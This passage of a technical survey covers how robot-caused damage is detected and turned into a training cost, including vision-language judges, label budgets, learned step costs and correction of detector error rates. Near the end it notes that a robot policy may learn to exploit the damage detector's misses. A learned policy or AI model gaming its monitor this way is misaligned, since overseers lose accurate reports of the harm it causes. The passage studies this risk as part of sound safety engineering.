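A newer specialist model shows a similar pattern, with higher accuracy. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a model with 27 billion parameters on 52,598 recorded episodes. It uses ten images of an attempt to estimate the probability that the task succeeded. On 268 new episodes from the same type of robot arm, its balanced accuracy was 95.2%. This is far above any result in the table, but the test was easier because the model had trained on that type of arm.

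Chen reports a different score for 459 episodes from unfamiliar laboratories and robots: the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. This was 0.890 for RoboJev and 0.900 for the model it started from. Extra training therefore seems worthwhile if the detector will be used on the robot it was trained on, but it may not help on other robots.

### What the judges can and cannot see

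The models' scores depended more on what they had to detect than on the type of robot or task. They did well when they only had to identify which object had moved, but badly when success depended on a small detail of contact, such as whether a peg was fully seated. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, scored 0.89 on recordings of a robot moving items between bins, while no model exceeded 0.60 on the assembly tasks in the main comparison. Gemma did reach between 0.61 and 0.65 on those tasks in later runs with different settings and edited images.

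This is fairly encouraging for drops and toppled objects, which usually involve large movements, and discouraging for chips and cracks. But the models also missed some obvious drops. In one recording, an apple falls from the gripper on the way to a bowl, which is empty in every later image. Gemma's output still described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl and labeled the task a success.

That recording belongs to a set of 30 scripted failures in household kitchens, which is probably the closest of the 14 sources to the mishaps discussed here. Gemini caught 40% of these failures in the main comparison and 57% in another run. With so few recordings, neither figure is precise, but both are too low for a detector meant to catch most damage.

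The apple is an example of Gemma's bias towards answering "success" when the evidence is unclear. Gemma also answered "success" when one camera angle made the gripper appear to hold some grapes, although two other views showed them still on the table. Navasardyan and colleagues found this bias by reading one model's reasoning, without a fixed procedure, so its size is uncertain and other models may not share it. Two of the specialists had the opposite bias. A damage detector with Gemma's bias would miss real events, and the measured cost would be too low.

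More reasoning did not seem to help. Gemma's explanations averaged 1,868 characters when it was wrong and 1,464 when it was right, perhaps because it wrote more about the harder recordings.

### Voting and cropping

Navasardyan and colleagues tried two ways to improve the results without training a model. One was a majority vote of the three best models. It scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best model alone in that comparison, and took about three times as much computation. If the three models had made their mistakes independently, the vote should have scored roughly 0.83, so they must often have been wrong about the same recordings. On the assembly tasks, the vote scored only 0.55.

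The other method was to crop the images. A model received four images and the instruction, and drew a rectangle around the part of the scene that would show whether the attempt had worked. The judge then received only that part of the view from each fixed camera. With Gemini in both roles, the average rose by 2.3 points, from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. Results improved by almost 11 points on one simulated source but got worse on three others.

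Cropping could cause a damage detector to miss damage, because the rectangle surrounds the part of the scene that shows whether the task succeeded. If the robot puts a plate in a rack and its elbow knocks over a glass at the other end of the counter, the glass may be outside the cropped image. The detector would need the whole scene, or a separate close-up of each fragile object.

### Success and damage are different questions

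All of these scores measure how well a model can tell whether the robot completed its task, but many failed attempts do no damage. In *FailBench*'s bin-picking source, 61 of the 67 failures were timeouts. In the enlarged FAILURE dataset, 22 failures were misses. A cost based on task failure would penalize these timeouts and misses as if something had broken. It would also add little to training, because the task reward is already lower when the task fails.

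A success judge would also pass attempts that complete the task but do damage, like most of GR00T's microwave openings. *SafeStage* (2026) calls these unsafe successes. It argues that counting collisions is not enough to detect them, since a robot has to touch things to do its work. Its evaluation relies on object positions and contacts from the simulator, which a real robot would not have.

*RoboVAD* (2026) is a collection of real robot-arm videos for testing whether a detector can find the individual frames in which something goes wrong. Finding those frames would help determine which movement caused any damage. But its anomalies include any visible departure from the intended interaction, so a clumsy grasp can count as well as a fall.

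*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a more direct test. The researchers name an object the robot must avoid, such as a wine bottle, and ask a vision-language model whether there has been a failure. A failure means that the object topples, or that the robot or something it is holding or pushing touches the object. The models, which include Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, judge single images, pairs of images and short clips. The single-image test uses 250 images of failures and 250 harmless images, with contacts identified from simulator records.

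This is a good way to ask about toppled objects because the question names the object and doesn't depend on whether the task succeeded. But a light touch on the bottle still counts as a failure.

The low base rate of damage would be a serious problem even if a model detected damage as accurately as the best model in *FailBench* classified success. Suppose it had a sensitivity of 77% and a false-alarm rate of 23%, for a balanced accuracy of 0.77. In 1,000 episodes of which 20 involve damage, it would flag about 15 real events and 225 false ones, a precision of 6%. If sensitivity and specificity were both 95.2%, RoboJev's score on its own type of robot, precision would be about 29%. Newer models may well do better than Gemini 3 Flash, from 2025, but to be useful they would mainly need a much lower false-alarm rate.

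A camera will also miss some events however good the model is. Fan and colleagues give two examples from successful simulated runs. In one, the contact force exceeded the limit for less than one control step, which would be very hard to see in a video. In the other, the robot pushed a nearby object out of place, where it stayed until the end of the episode. A detector could find the displaced object by comparing the first and last images, which is also the easiest way to find a toppled glass.

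People also find brief contact hard to see. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) tested whether models could recognize when a robot in a simulated home bumped into people or its surroundings. Contact with the surroundings was the models' main weakness, and adding depth images did not solve it. A human expert was far more accurate overall but had the same weakness. Labels that people make from video will therefore also contain errors for bumps that leave no visible trace, and a force sensor or microphone may provide better labels.

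## What labels cost and how to need fewer of them

Damage is expensive to label because it is rare, producing an example usually destroys something, and it is often unclear when the damage began. A team also has to pay for two sets of examples, one to train the detector and another to test it.

Timing is a problem even for objects in the gripper, because one grasp can contain several fractures. The *SAFE* recordings contain 191 fractures in 89 grasps. For slips, the researchers didn't mark a starting time. They labelled each one-second lift as a whole, then cut it into two half-second windows with the same label. If the bottle slid only during the second half, the first window has the wrong label.

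Accidents away from the gripper are even harder to label. If the robot nudges a glass that rolls for a while before it falls and shatters, one person may mark the accident at the nudge and another at the impact.

### Waiting for accidents or staging them

If one episode in 200 ends in damage, a robot needs about 20,000 episodes to produce 100 natural examples. At one minute per episode, including resetting the scene, that takes 333 hours of robot time, or about eight working weeks. Somebody also has to find the 100 recordings among the 20,000. If training brings the rate down to one in 2,000, the next 100 examples will take ten times as long.

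A rate this low is realistic. In the experiment by Chuang and colleagues, the policy with motion capture and a safety filter dropped an object in 4 of 1,200 attempts, or one in 300. At about 10 seconds per attempt, collecting 100 drops from that policy would have taken about 83 hours.

Staging is much faster. If a person needs three minutes to set up a glass, break it and sweep up, 100 breakages take five hours and 100 glasses. But 100 examples are too few to both train a detector and measure its sensitivity precisely. Testing on all 100 leaves none for training, and a detector that catches 90 of them could still have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 83% to 94%.

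Staged examples also cover only the accidents that somebody thought of, and a classifier can learn to recognize the staging instead of the accident. *SAFE* produced slips by varying the object's weight and the grip. The heavier water bottle slipped in all ten lifts and the heavier soap bottle in 31 of 41, but the lighter soap bottle slipped in only one of ten. The data therefore has no example of the heavier water bottle held firmly, and a classifier could get some of its answers right just by recognizing heavy objects.

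A detector also can't learn what ordinary work looks and sounds like from staged breakages alone. Harmless recordings are easy to collect, since 199 of every 200 episodes provide one, and a team could combine them with staged damage. But the detector might then learn to recognize the staging, for example from the lighting or the motionless arm. A partial remedy is to stage near misses in the same set-up, such as knocking the same glass over onto a towel.

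### What earlier detectors spent

The table lists what several of the projects described so far recorded. The units differ, and few of the projects reported hours.

| Project | Instruments | Objects or scenes | Amount recorded | Positive examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*, fracture | Two piezoelectric films, motor readings, fast camera | Eggs and potato chips | 93 grasps | 191 fractures in 89 grasps |
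| *SAFE*, slip | The same films and motor readings | Soap bottle, paper cup, water bottle | 159 one-second lifts | 72 lifts with slip |
| Jian and colleagues | Pressure array, accelerometer, motorized stand | 37 objects | 1.4 million frames, up to 1.6 hours | About 330,000 slip frames |
| Chuang and colleagues | Eight motion-capture cameras | Four objects | 4,800 attempts, 13.3 hours | 154 drops |
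| Inceoglu and colleagues (2023) | Colour and depth camera, microphone | Tabletop tasks | 324 attempts | 172 failures, 73 of them spills, overflows or overturned objects |
| Schenck and Fox (2017) | Thermal and colour cameras, heated water | Pouring into containers | 1,009 pours | Liquid in the pours, but no labels for spilled water |
| Yeghiyan and colleagues | Thermal and colour cameras | Floors in two rooms | 4,000 images | 2,000 images of spills |

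The largest count is less impressive than it seems, because a single slip produces many frames and a machine can cause slips repeatedly without harming the object. None of these projects recorded a robot breaking glass or crockery.

### Breaking things on purpose

Some researchers have accepted the destruction as part of training. Ishikawa and colleagues (2022), in *Learning by Breaking*, used touch data to teach a robot to anticipate fracture while handling food. Training requires recordings of the moments just before the food breaks, so the robot has to keep squeezing until it does. Every positive example uses up a piece of food, and a detector for another food may need its own broken samples.

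Yagawa and colleagues (2023) replaced the food with reusable breakable stand-ins, from which the robot learns signs of fracture that are meant to carry over to real food. If they do, the number of examples depends on the robot's time rather than the supply of fragile objects.

Such stand-ins probably suit some sensors better than others. According to *SAFE*, earlier work on fracture during grasping relied mainly on pressure or deformation. A stand-in that gives way suddenly under a rising force could produce a pressure pattern similar to that of breaking food. The stand-in is less likely to sound like a breaking wineglass, so training a detector that uses a microphone would still require breaking some real glass.

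### From an unsafe segment to an unsafe step

Another way to save money is to ask for less detailed labels. Saying that something broke during an episode takes much less effort than saying at which step it broke. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) presents a method, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback, that learns a cost for each step from these coarse labels. After each round of training, an evaluator (a person or a program) views an episode cut into segments and marks a segment as unsafe if anything unsafe happened in it.

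Let $p_t$ be the network's estimate of the probability that step $t$ was safe. A segment is safe only if all its steps are, so

$$P(\text{segment safe}) = \prod_t p_t$$

The standard way to train the network would be to maximize the probability of the evaluator's answers. The loss, the number that training reduces, would be $-\log \prod_t p_t$ for a safe segment and $-\log(1-\prod_t p_t)$ for an unsafe one. The loss for unsafe segments works poorly when they are long. If the network gives each of 500 steps a 99% probability of being safe, the product is $0.99^{500}$, or 0.7%. The network therefore already predicts the "unsafe" label with over 99% confidence, so it learns almost nothing about which step made the segment unsafe. When Chirra and colleagues tried this loss, the training signal quickly vanished or exploded.

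They therefore replaced $1-\prod_t p_t$ with $\prod_t (1-p_t)$. If we treat the steps as independent, the original expression is the probability that at least one step was unsafe, and the replacement is the probability that they all were. The replacement can't be larger, so the new loss is never smaller than the original, and reducing it also lowers the ceiling on the original. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the new loss splits into one term per step:

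$$-\sum_t \log p_t \;\text{ (safe segment)} \qquad -\sum_t \log(1-p_t) \;\text{ (unsafe segment)}$$

This is ordinary classification of single steps in which every step takes the label of its segment. Many of these labels are wrong, but the errors partly cancel out over many segments. If a kind of step occurs $g$ times in safe segments and $b$ times in unsafe ones, the loss is smallest when

$$p^* = \frac{g}{g+b}$$

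The method gives a step a cost of 1 if $p^*$ is below one half, and otherwise 0. Some invented counts for a kitchen robot show how this works:

| Kind of step | In safe segments ($g$) | In unsafe segments ($b$) | $p^*$ | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a glass over the edge | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Reaching into the cupboard | 995 | 5 | 0.995 | 0 |
| Picking up the dustpan | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 1 |

The first two costs are right. The third is wrong, because the robot mostly needs the dustpan after something has already broken.

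### When the errors fall on the side of caution

Under ideal conditions, the only error this method makes is to assign a cost to a safe step, as in the dustpan example. An unsafe step makes its whole segment unsafe, so it never occurs in a safe segment. Its $g$ is therefore 0 and its cost is always 1. This means the estimated cost is never lower than the true cost, so any policy that stays within budget on the estimate also does so in reality.

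This guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- **The evaluator never misses anything.** Occasional random misses do little harm, because an unsafe step still gets a cost as long as most of the segments containing it have the right label. But if a detector supplies the labels and never hears hairline cracks, the movements that cause them will look safe.
- **The network's input shows the difference between safe and unsafe steps.** Closing the gripper with 5 newtons is fine for a jar and ruins a raspberry. If the input doesn't show which object the robot is holding, and the data has 1,000 jars and 10 raspberries, $p^*$ is about 0.99 and the crushed raspberries cost nothing.
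- **The labelled data includes every kind of step the policy takes.** The formula gives no answer for a step that has never occurred.
- **The trained network reaches the ideal solution**, which Chirra and colleagues don't prove for neural networks.

The second assumption matters most for rare damage. If the network can't distinguish a damaging step from a common harmless one, the harmless examples will nearly always outnumber the damaging ones, so the network will miss the damage.

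An overly cautious policy avoids useful movements. Chirra and colleagues suggest that this caution can persist because a policy that avoids a wrongly penalized step collects no new data to correct the mistake. They tried raising the budget by a fixed amount to compensate, which improved the reward in one task. But the guarantee no longer holds if the increase is larger than the overestimate, and nobody knows the size of the overestimate beforehand.

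### Results and label counts

Chirra and colleagues tested the method on 11 simulated tasks, mostly steering simple vehicles and making legged figures run. On seven tasks, it came within about 80% of the best run of an algorithm that received the true cost.

The number of labels varied widely between tasks. Seven tasks needed only one label per episode of 500 or 1,000 steps, and the evaluator viewed about 650 to 4,200 episodes. In the other four, the vehicle had to avoid small obstacles, and the evaluator labelled every step. The task that needed the most labels used 7,892 episodes of 1,000 steps, or almost 8 million labels. This was practical only because a script took the labels from the simulator's true cost.

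The obstacle tasks are worrying for damage detection because breakage is as brief as a collision. With longer segments in one of these tasks, the overestimate grew considerably and performance fell. This comparison may be too pessimistic, because those vehicles could collide dozens of times per episode and stay within budget. Almost every long segment therefore probably contained a collision, leaving few safe segments for comparison. A kitchen robot that does damage in one episode out of 200 has plenty of safe segments.

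Reusing a learned cost on a different robot could save many labels. In one study, researchers learned a cost with a simulated vehicle and used it, without new labels, to train a four-legged robot on the same task. They left the vehicle's own speed and acceleration out of the cost network's input, so the network received only information about the surroundings. In the obstacle task, the four-legged robot had an average cost of 37.3, within the budget of 40, and earned a reward of 1.20, compared with 1.45 using the true cost. Labels for breakage might transfer between robot arms in the same way if the cost depends on what happens to the crockery and not on the arm's joints.

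### Asking only about new kinds of episode

The method also reduces how many episodes the evaluator has to view. A program multiplies the numbers describing each situation by a fixed random matrix and keeps only the sign of each result, so similar situations tend to get the same string of pluses and minuses. The program treats a situation as new if its string has not occurred in the labelled data. The evaluator views an episode only if it contains at least a set number of new situations.

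Requests for labels become less frequent as training continues because the robot encounters fewer new situations. In one comparison, this method needed about 1,950 labelled episodes and did better than choosing 2,000 at random or choosing those the network was least certain about.

Rare damage can go unnoticed when a familiar movement cracks a plate for the first time. If the recorded data include only the positions of the arm and the plate, the episode looks like hundreds of others and nobody checks it. Adding the output of a sound or force detector might make it stand out.

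### Working out which step did it

Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, use the fact that some violations are permanent, as when a plate breaks. The network estimates the probability that nothing has gone wrong so far, as a product with one factor between 0 and 1 for each step. The cost of a step is the negative logarithm of its factor:

$$P(\text{no violation by step } t) = q_0 \, q_1 \cdots q_t \qquad c_t = -\log q_t$$

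If three steps have factors of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.10, the probability falls to about 0.10, and the costs are 0.01, 0.02 and 2.30. The third step accounts for nearly all of the total cost. The network also has a memory of earlier steps, so it could give a factor close to 1 to picking up a dustpan after a breakage, because the damage has already happened.

The user sets the share of episodes that should be free of violations. For a share of 90%, the cost budget is $-\log 0.9$, or 0.105 per episode. An average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so a policy within this budget is predicted to avoid violations in at least 90% of episodes. Allowing damage in one episode out of 200 would require a budget of 0.005. Low and colleagues did not test limits stricter than one in 100.

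They tried the method on 12 simulated tasks in which an episode became unacceptable when its total cost exceeded 25. With 1,000 labelled episodes per run, the average cost was below 25 in all 12. The main comparison covered eight of these tasks. The method used about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled episodes, while Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback used about 3,200 to 15,200 and exceeded the limit in one task.

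These counts understate the labelling work. Each episode had a label every 20 steps (every 5 in the shorter tasks), so a 1,000-step episode had 50 labels. For permanent damage, a person could supply all 50 by marking the moment of breakage to within 20 steps. The counts also leave out a separate set of labelled episodes used to train the network beforehand. In four tasks where the researchers skipped this earlier training, the policies still met the limit but mostly earned less reward.

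Results were less reliable with one label at the end of each episode. Even with 5,000 labelled episodes, the average cost exceeded 25 in two of four tasks and was 50.8 in one of them. In that same task, the average was 21.3 with 1,000 episodes labelled every 20 steps. Labels that give approximate timing therefore seem worth collecting.

Low and colleagues also flipped some of the labels at random. Average cost stayed below 25 in three of four tasks when 10% of labels were wrong, but in only one when 20% were wrong. Even a 10% error rate would be far more harmful when damage is rare. If five of 1,000 episodes involved damage, the labels would correctly report damage in about 4 or 5 episodes and falsely report it in about 100.

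In a small test, a human evaluator labelled 100 episodes per run by whether a simulated running figure fell over. Afterwards, the figure stayed upright in 20 of 30 attempts with *TraCeS* and in 15 of 30 with Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Finding when a failure began

In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) ask people to label the exact timing of failures, but only in a few carefully chosen episodes. They define failure as the robot no longer making progress, for example because it has missed the object or got stuck, so their results don't show how well the method detects damage.

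One detector reads the internal activity of a vision-language-action (VLA) policy and scores each step for signs of failure. It first trains on rough labels from a program, which need no human annotation. The program gives a high failure score to steps where the policy's planned movements are unusually large or contradict the plan it made a moment earlier. The researchers then pick the episodes where the detector's scores are least certain, label them frame by frame and train it further.

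The budget for detailed labels was 15% of the episodes, which works out at between 14 and 23 per policy, depending on whether the percentage applies to the training episodes or to all episodes of the training tasks. Ma and colleagues measured the chance that the detector scores a random failing step above a random normal one, so guessing gets 50%. On new tasks with the policy $\pi_0$, the results were:

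| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Rough labels only | 30.7% |
| Detailed labels only, same budget | 61.8% |
| Rough labels, then detailed labels for random episodes | 78.3% |
| Rough labels, then detailed labels for uncertain episodes | 90.5% |

The choice of episodes made a large difference here. With another policy, OpenVLA, the full method scored only 63.0%, slightly below the 64.7% of an earlier detector that copies the episode's label to every step. For the evaluation, Ma and colleagues had to inspect 1,500 episodes frame by frame, so testing took far more labelling than training.

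A damage detector would need rough labels based on something other than consistent movement, since a policy can drop a cup and keep moving consistently. Sudden loud sounds or objects that end up lower than they started would be better signs. Choosing uncertain episodes to label also won't uncover damage that the detector confidently classifies as harmless.

### Labels from simulators and vision-language models

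A simulator can break any number of objects without a mess. *Breaking Bad*, by Sellán, Chen and colleagues, contains over one million fractured objects simulated from ten thousand originals. A simulator can also record exactly when each crack forms and compute quantities that are hard to measure in a real object, such as the internal stress that Ikemura and colleagues used as a penalty.

But the accuracy of the labels depends on the physical values used in the simulation. *SceneAgent* (2026) includes simulated ceramic jars that shatter when they fall or when a robot hand pushes them off a pedestal. Every jar has the same strength, stiffness, density and fracture energy (the energy needed to create new crack surface). These values are engineering assumptions because a scan can't measure them. Errors in such values cause systematic labeling errors. In the simulator used by Balaji and colleagues,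 a load of 16 destroys a wineglass. If the real glass survives loads up to 20, every load between 16 and 20 gets a false label, and training on more simulated data reinforces the error.

Vision-language models can label real recordings cheaply, but at the accuracy of the best model in *FailBench*, nearly all their reports of rare damage would be false alarms. Such a model would be more useful as a filter. If it flagged 77% of the damaging episodes and 23% of the harmless ones, a person would have to check 4,654 recordings instead of 20,000 to find 77 of the 100 natural examples of damage. But the 23 missed events would probably be hard to see, and a detector trained on the rest would tend to miss similar events.

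A test set labeled by the same simulator or model would hide these errors, because the detector would be marked correct for repeating them. A team that saves money on training labels should therefore spend some of the savings on a test set of real breakages checked by people.

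## Turning detector output into a cost

A trained detector outputs a score for every window, but the multiplier requires one cost per episode. For the same detector, the choice of rules for converting scores into a cost can change the result severalfold. The detector's errors also change how much actual damage a given budget permits.

### From scores to events

Suppose a detector gives ten half-second windows in a row these fracture scores:

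| Window | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, windows 3, 5, 6 and 9 are alarms, so a cost that counts alarms is 4. Sound detectors usually merge alarms in neighbouring windows into one event with a start and an end, as *Post-Processing Independent Evaluation of Sound Event Detection Systems* (2023) describes. Windows 5 and 6 then form a single event, and the cost is 3. If the program also merges alarms separated by a single window, windows 3 to 6 become one event and the cost is 2. If it then discards events that last a single window, the cost is 1.

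The right choice among these depends on what happened. Merging detections across short gaps works for an egg that cracks in stages, because it should count as one break, but it would also count two glasses that break a second apart as one.

A median filter both removes short alarms and closes short gaps, by giving each window the most common result among itself and its neighbours. With a filter three windows long, the example has one event, from window 4 to window 6. *Towards duration robust weakly supervised sound event detection* (2021) instead uses double thresholding, in which a high threshold finds an event and a lower one determines how far it extends. With thresholds of 0.75 and 0.35, windows 5 and 6 start an event that extends back to window 3, and window 9 is excluded. The paper argues that these settings depend less on event duration, which would help a detector that must detect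 both slow-cracking eggs and snapping potato chips.

*Sound Event Bounding Boxes* (2024) uses sharp changes in the score to mark tentative events, then merges two of them if the dip between them is slight. It gives each event the average of its scores, which is 0.7 for windows 3 to 6, and applies the threshold to that average.

The choice of post-processing can matter about as much as a better network. In *RealDESED*, Schmid, Primus and colleagues (2026) tested a sound detector on recordings that people made in their own homes, using a score that rewards correct timing and penalizes false alarms. The network's raw output scored 0.662. A median filter raised the score to 0.693, and bounding boxes raised it to 0.731. For cutlery and dishes, the score rose from 0.544 to 0.637. Breakage was not among the 15 kinds of sound tested, but clattering dishes are an obvious source of false alarms for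 a breakage detector.

Some medical detectors have stricter rules. *Hybrid Spike-Encoded Spiking Neural Networks for Real-Time EEG Seizure Detection* also uses half-second windows, but reports a seizure only after ten positive windows in a row. This works because the seizures in its data last about 10 seconds or more and span at least 39 overlapping windows. A half-second fracture is far too short for this rule. *Effiformer* counts all detections within a minute of an earlier one as the same event. A similar rule would stop a damage detector from adding a cost for every fragment of one glass, but it would also miss a second glass broken in the same minute.

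### From windows to episodes

The *SAFE* detector wrongly reported a fracture in 5.7% of harmless windows. A 20-second episode has 40 half-second windows, so if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false fracture is

$$1 - (1 - 0.057)^{40} \approx 0.90$$

A cost that sums over the windows does even worse, because harmless episodes would have an average cost of 2.3, which is 46 times a budget of 0.05.

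Requiring two alarms in a row reduces the chance of a false report to about 12%, again assuming independent errors. But it also causes more misses. About half of the fractures in the *SAFE* data were short enough to fit in a single window, so they might never produce two alarms in a row.

The errors are unlikely to be independent, because neighbouring windows often contain the same motor noise or the same rattling object. If false alarms come in groups of four consecutive windows, an average of 2.3 per episode is about 0.57 groups, and roughly 44% of harmless episodes contain at least one group. Requiring two alarms in a row would still flag all of these episodes. Assuming independence therefore overestimates how often the single-alarm rule flags harmless episodes and underestimates it for the two-alarm rule.

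The problem is worse when the detector runs live. *SAFE* then classifies the latest half second of data about 104 times a second, so successive classifications share about 98% of their data. A second alarm in a row would come about 10 milliseconds after the first and add almost no evidence. The rule would have to require alarms over a set length of time, such as most of half a second.

The 5.7% false-alarm rate also comes from test windows with many loud harmless sounds, and an ordinary episode probably has more quiet stretches. If only 8 of an episode's 40 windows are that loud, and quiet windows never cause false alarms, the chance of at least one false fracture detection drops from 90% to about 37%.

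Sensitivity per window can be just as misleading. In *Automatic Detection Of Noise Events at Shooting Range Using Machine Learning* (2021), several models had combined error rates below 10% on single windows, yet 30.5% of noise events went undetected. *SzCORE* (2024) warns that counting by window and counting by event can lead to very different conclusions about a seizure detector. According to *Threshold Independent Evaluation of Sound Event Detection Scores* (2022), counting by segment gives long events too much weight, while counting by event penalizes a detector that reports one event in several pieces. A team that budgets in damaging episodes should therefore measure the detector's errors per episode, after all merging.

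### When most reports are wrong

If a share $\pi$ of windows contains a fracture, and the detector has sensitivity $s$ and false-alarm rate $f$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The share of fracture reports that are right is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.056), or about 14%, if the detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5.7%, and fractures occur in 1% of windows. In the detector's own test, where fractures were far more common, 81% of reports were right. For half the reports to be right at a base rate of 1%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.9%.

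*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a similar drop for a program that detects failures by AI agents in airline and retail tasks. Its score was about 0.97 on a test set made up mostly of failures, but would be expected to fall to 0.06 if only 1% of runs failed. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) connects this effect to the base-rate fallacy, people's tendency to ignore how rare something is when they interpret a test result.

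The agent study sets its threshold using only runs known to be fine, so it needs no examples of failure. A robotics team could do the same with 1,000 harmless episodes. It would record the highest event score in each episode and set the threshold so that only ten episodes exceed it, for a false-alarm rate of about 1%. This method doesn't measure how many real breakages the detector would miss.

### What a budget really permits

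Low precision means that the algorithm often penalizes the wrong episodes, but a budget only limits the average. Let $p$ be the share of episodes with real damage, and let $s$ and $f$ now be the detector's sensitivity and false-alarm rate per episode. The detector reports damage in a share $s$ of the damaging episodes and a share $f$ of the others, so the measured rate is

$$m = sp + f(1-p)$$

Constrained training keeps $m$ at or below the budget $d$. As long as $s$ is greater than $f$, the true damage rate can then be as high as

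$$p_{\max} = \frac{d-f}{s-f}$$

Here is what happens with a budget of 0.05, or damage in one episode out of 20:

- **With $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.02$**, the budget permits 0.03 / 0.88, or 3.4%. False alarms use up part of the budget, so the limit is stricter than the engineer intended.
- **With $s = 0.5$ and $f = 0$**, it permits 10%, which is twice the budget, because the detector misses half the damage.
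- **With $f = 0.06$**, even a policy that never damages anything has a measured rate of 6%. The multiplier keeps rising, and being more careful with the crockery won't bring it down.

The remedy is to compare the measured rate with a corrected budget. If the true rate should be at most $d$, the corrected budget is

$$d' = sd + f(1-d)$$

In the first case, false alarms add 0.019 and misses subtract 0.005, so the budget should rise by 0.014 to 0.064. In the second case, it should fall to 0.025. If the detector in the third case has a sensitivity of 0.9, its corrected budget is 0.102. Unlike the fixed increase that Chirra and colleagues tried, this correction is calculated from the detector's error rates.

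If the cost counts damage events instead of damaging episodes, the corrected budget is $sd + \phi$, where $s$ is the sensitivity per event and $\phi$ is the average number of false events per episode.

### The estimator behind the correction

Solving the equation for the measured rate gives an estimate of the true one:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978 to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains it in terms of specificity, which is $1-f$. In the invented example near the start, the detector reported damage in 6.7% of the 1,000 episodes. The estimator gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, the true rate.

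An engineer could use the estimator to correct the rate in each batch, but correcting the budget is safer. The two are closely related, because

$$m - d' = (s-f)(p-d)$$

On average, the multiplier therefore moves in the same direction as with a perfect detector, but $s-f$ times as fast. The batch estimate can also be negative. If the detector with $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.02$ flags nothing in a batch of 50 episodes, the estimated damage rate is −2.3%. A program that rounds such values up to zero will overestimate the average damage rate over many batches.

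The correction can also go into the signal. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) does this for rewards that a sensor sometimes reports wrongly. Applied to a damage cost, its formula gives a flagged episode a cost of $(1-f)/(s-f)$ and an unflagged one a cost of $-f/(s-f)$. For the same detector, these are 1.11 and −0.023. The average cost is then 1 over damaging episodes and 0 over harmless ones. But the corrected signal is noisier than the true one, and the noise grows as $s$ and $f$ get closer. The simple version also assumes the same error rates in every situation, which is doubtful for a microphone on a robot that is louder in some movements than in others.

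### How precisely the error rates must be known

Because the estimator divides by $s-f$, it magnifies errors in the other numbers. For a detector as accurate as the best model in *FailBench*, $s-f$ would be about 0.54, so an error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes an error of nearly two points in the estimate. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes the same problem in language models that grade other models' answers, where this correction has become popular.

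In a medical example from Edwards and colleagues, a rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%), and the corrected estimate was 2.4%. But the standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mainly because the false-alarm rate was estimated from only 32 uninfected people. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

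Robot failure detectors often have equally small tests. On a real robot's stove task, the best monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* caught 8 of 11 failures and raised a false alarm in one of 8 successes. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate from about 0.3% to 53%. If this were a damage detector and the target were a 5% damage rate, the corrected budget could be from 0.04 to 0.54, even if we take the sensitivity to be exactly 8/11.

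Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the uncertainty:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}) \approx \frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{m(1-m)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{n_0} + p^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{n_1}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of episodes that only the detector has judged, and $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of harmless and damaging episodes that people have reviewed. With $p = 0.05$, $s = 0.9$, $f = 0.02$, $n = 1{,}000$, $n_0 = 500$ and $n_1 = 100$, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 2.8% to 7.2%. Almost all of the variance comes from the limited number of episodes and uncertainty in the false-alarm rate. The sensitivity term contributes only about 2% because it is multiplied by $p^2$.

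Lee and colleagues recommend starting with about ten reviews of each kind, then using a program to decide how to divide the rest. In one of their examples, it took about 200 reviews to get an interval narrower than 0.1. That width may be good enough for grading a chatbot, but it is about twice a damage budget of 0.05. Lee and colleagues also use an adjusted interval because the one Rogan and Gladen originally proposed performs poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*.

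### Reviewing episodes during training

The detector's error rates can change during training because the robot moves in new ways and because the policy may learn to exploit the detector's misses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the same $s$ and $f$ can be used for several models only if the judge's error rates are the same for each. Successive versions of a robot policy raise the same issue, since a faster policy will probably make more noise, which could change the detector's error rates.

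People therefore need to keep reviewing training episodes, including some that the detector did not flag, because every miss is an unflagged episode. Suppose a robot has completed 10,000 episodes, 100 of them with damage, and the detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. It flags 90 damaging episodes and 198 harmless ones. The 9,712 unflagged episodes include the 10 damaging ones it missed.

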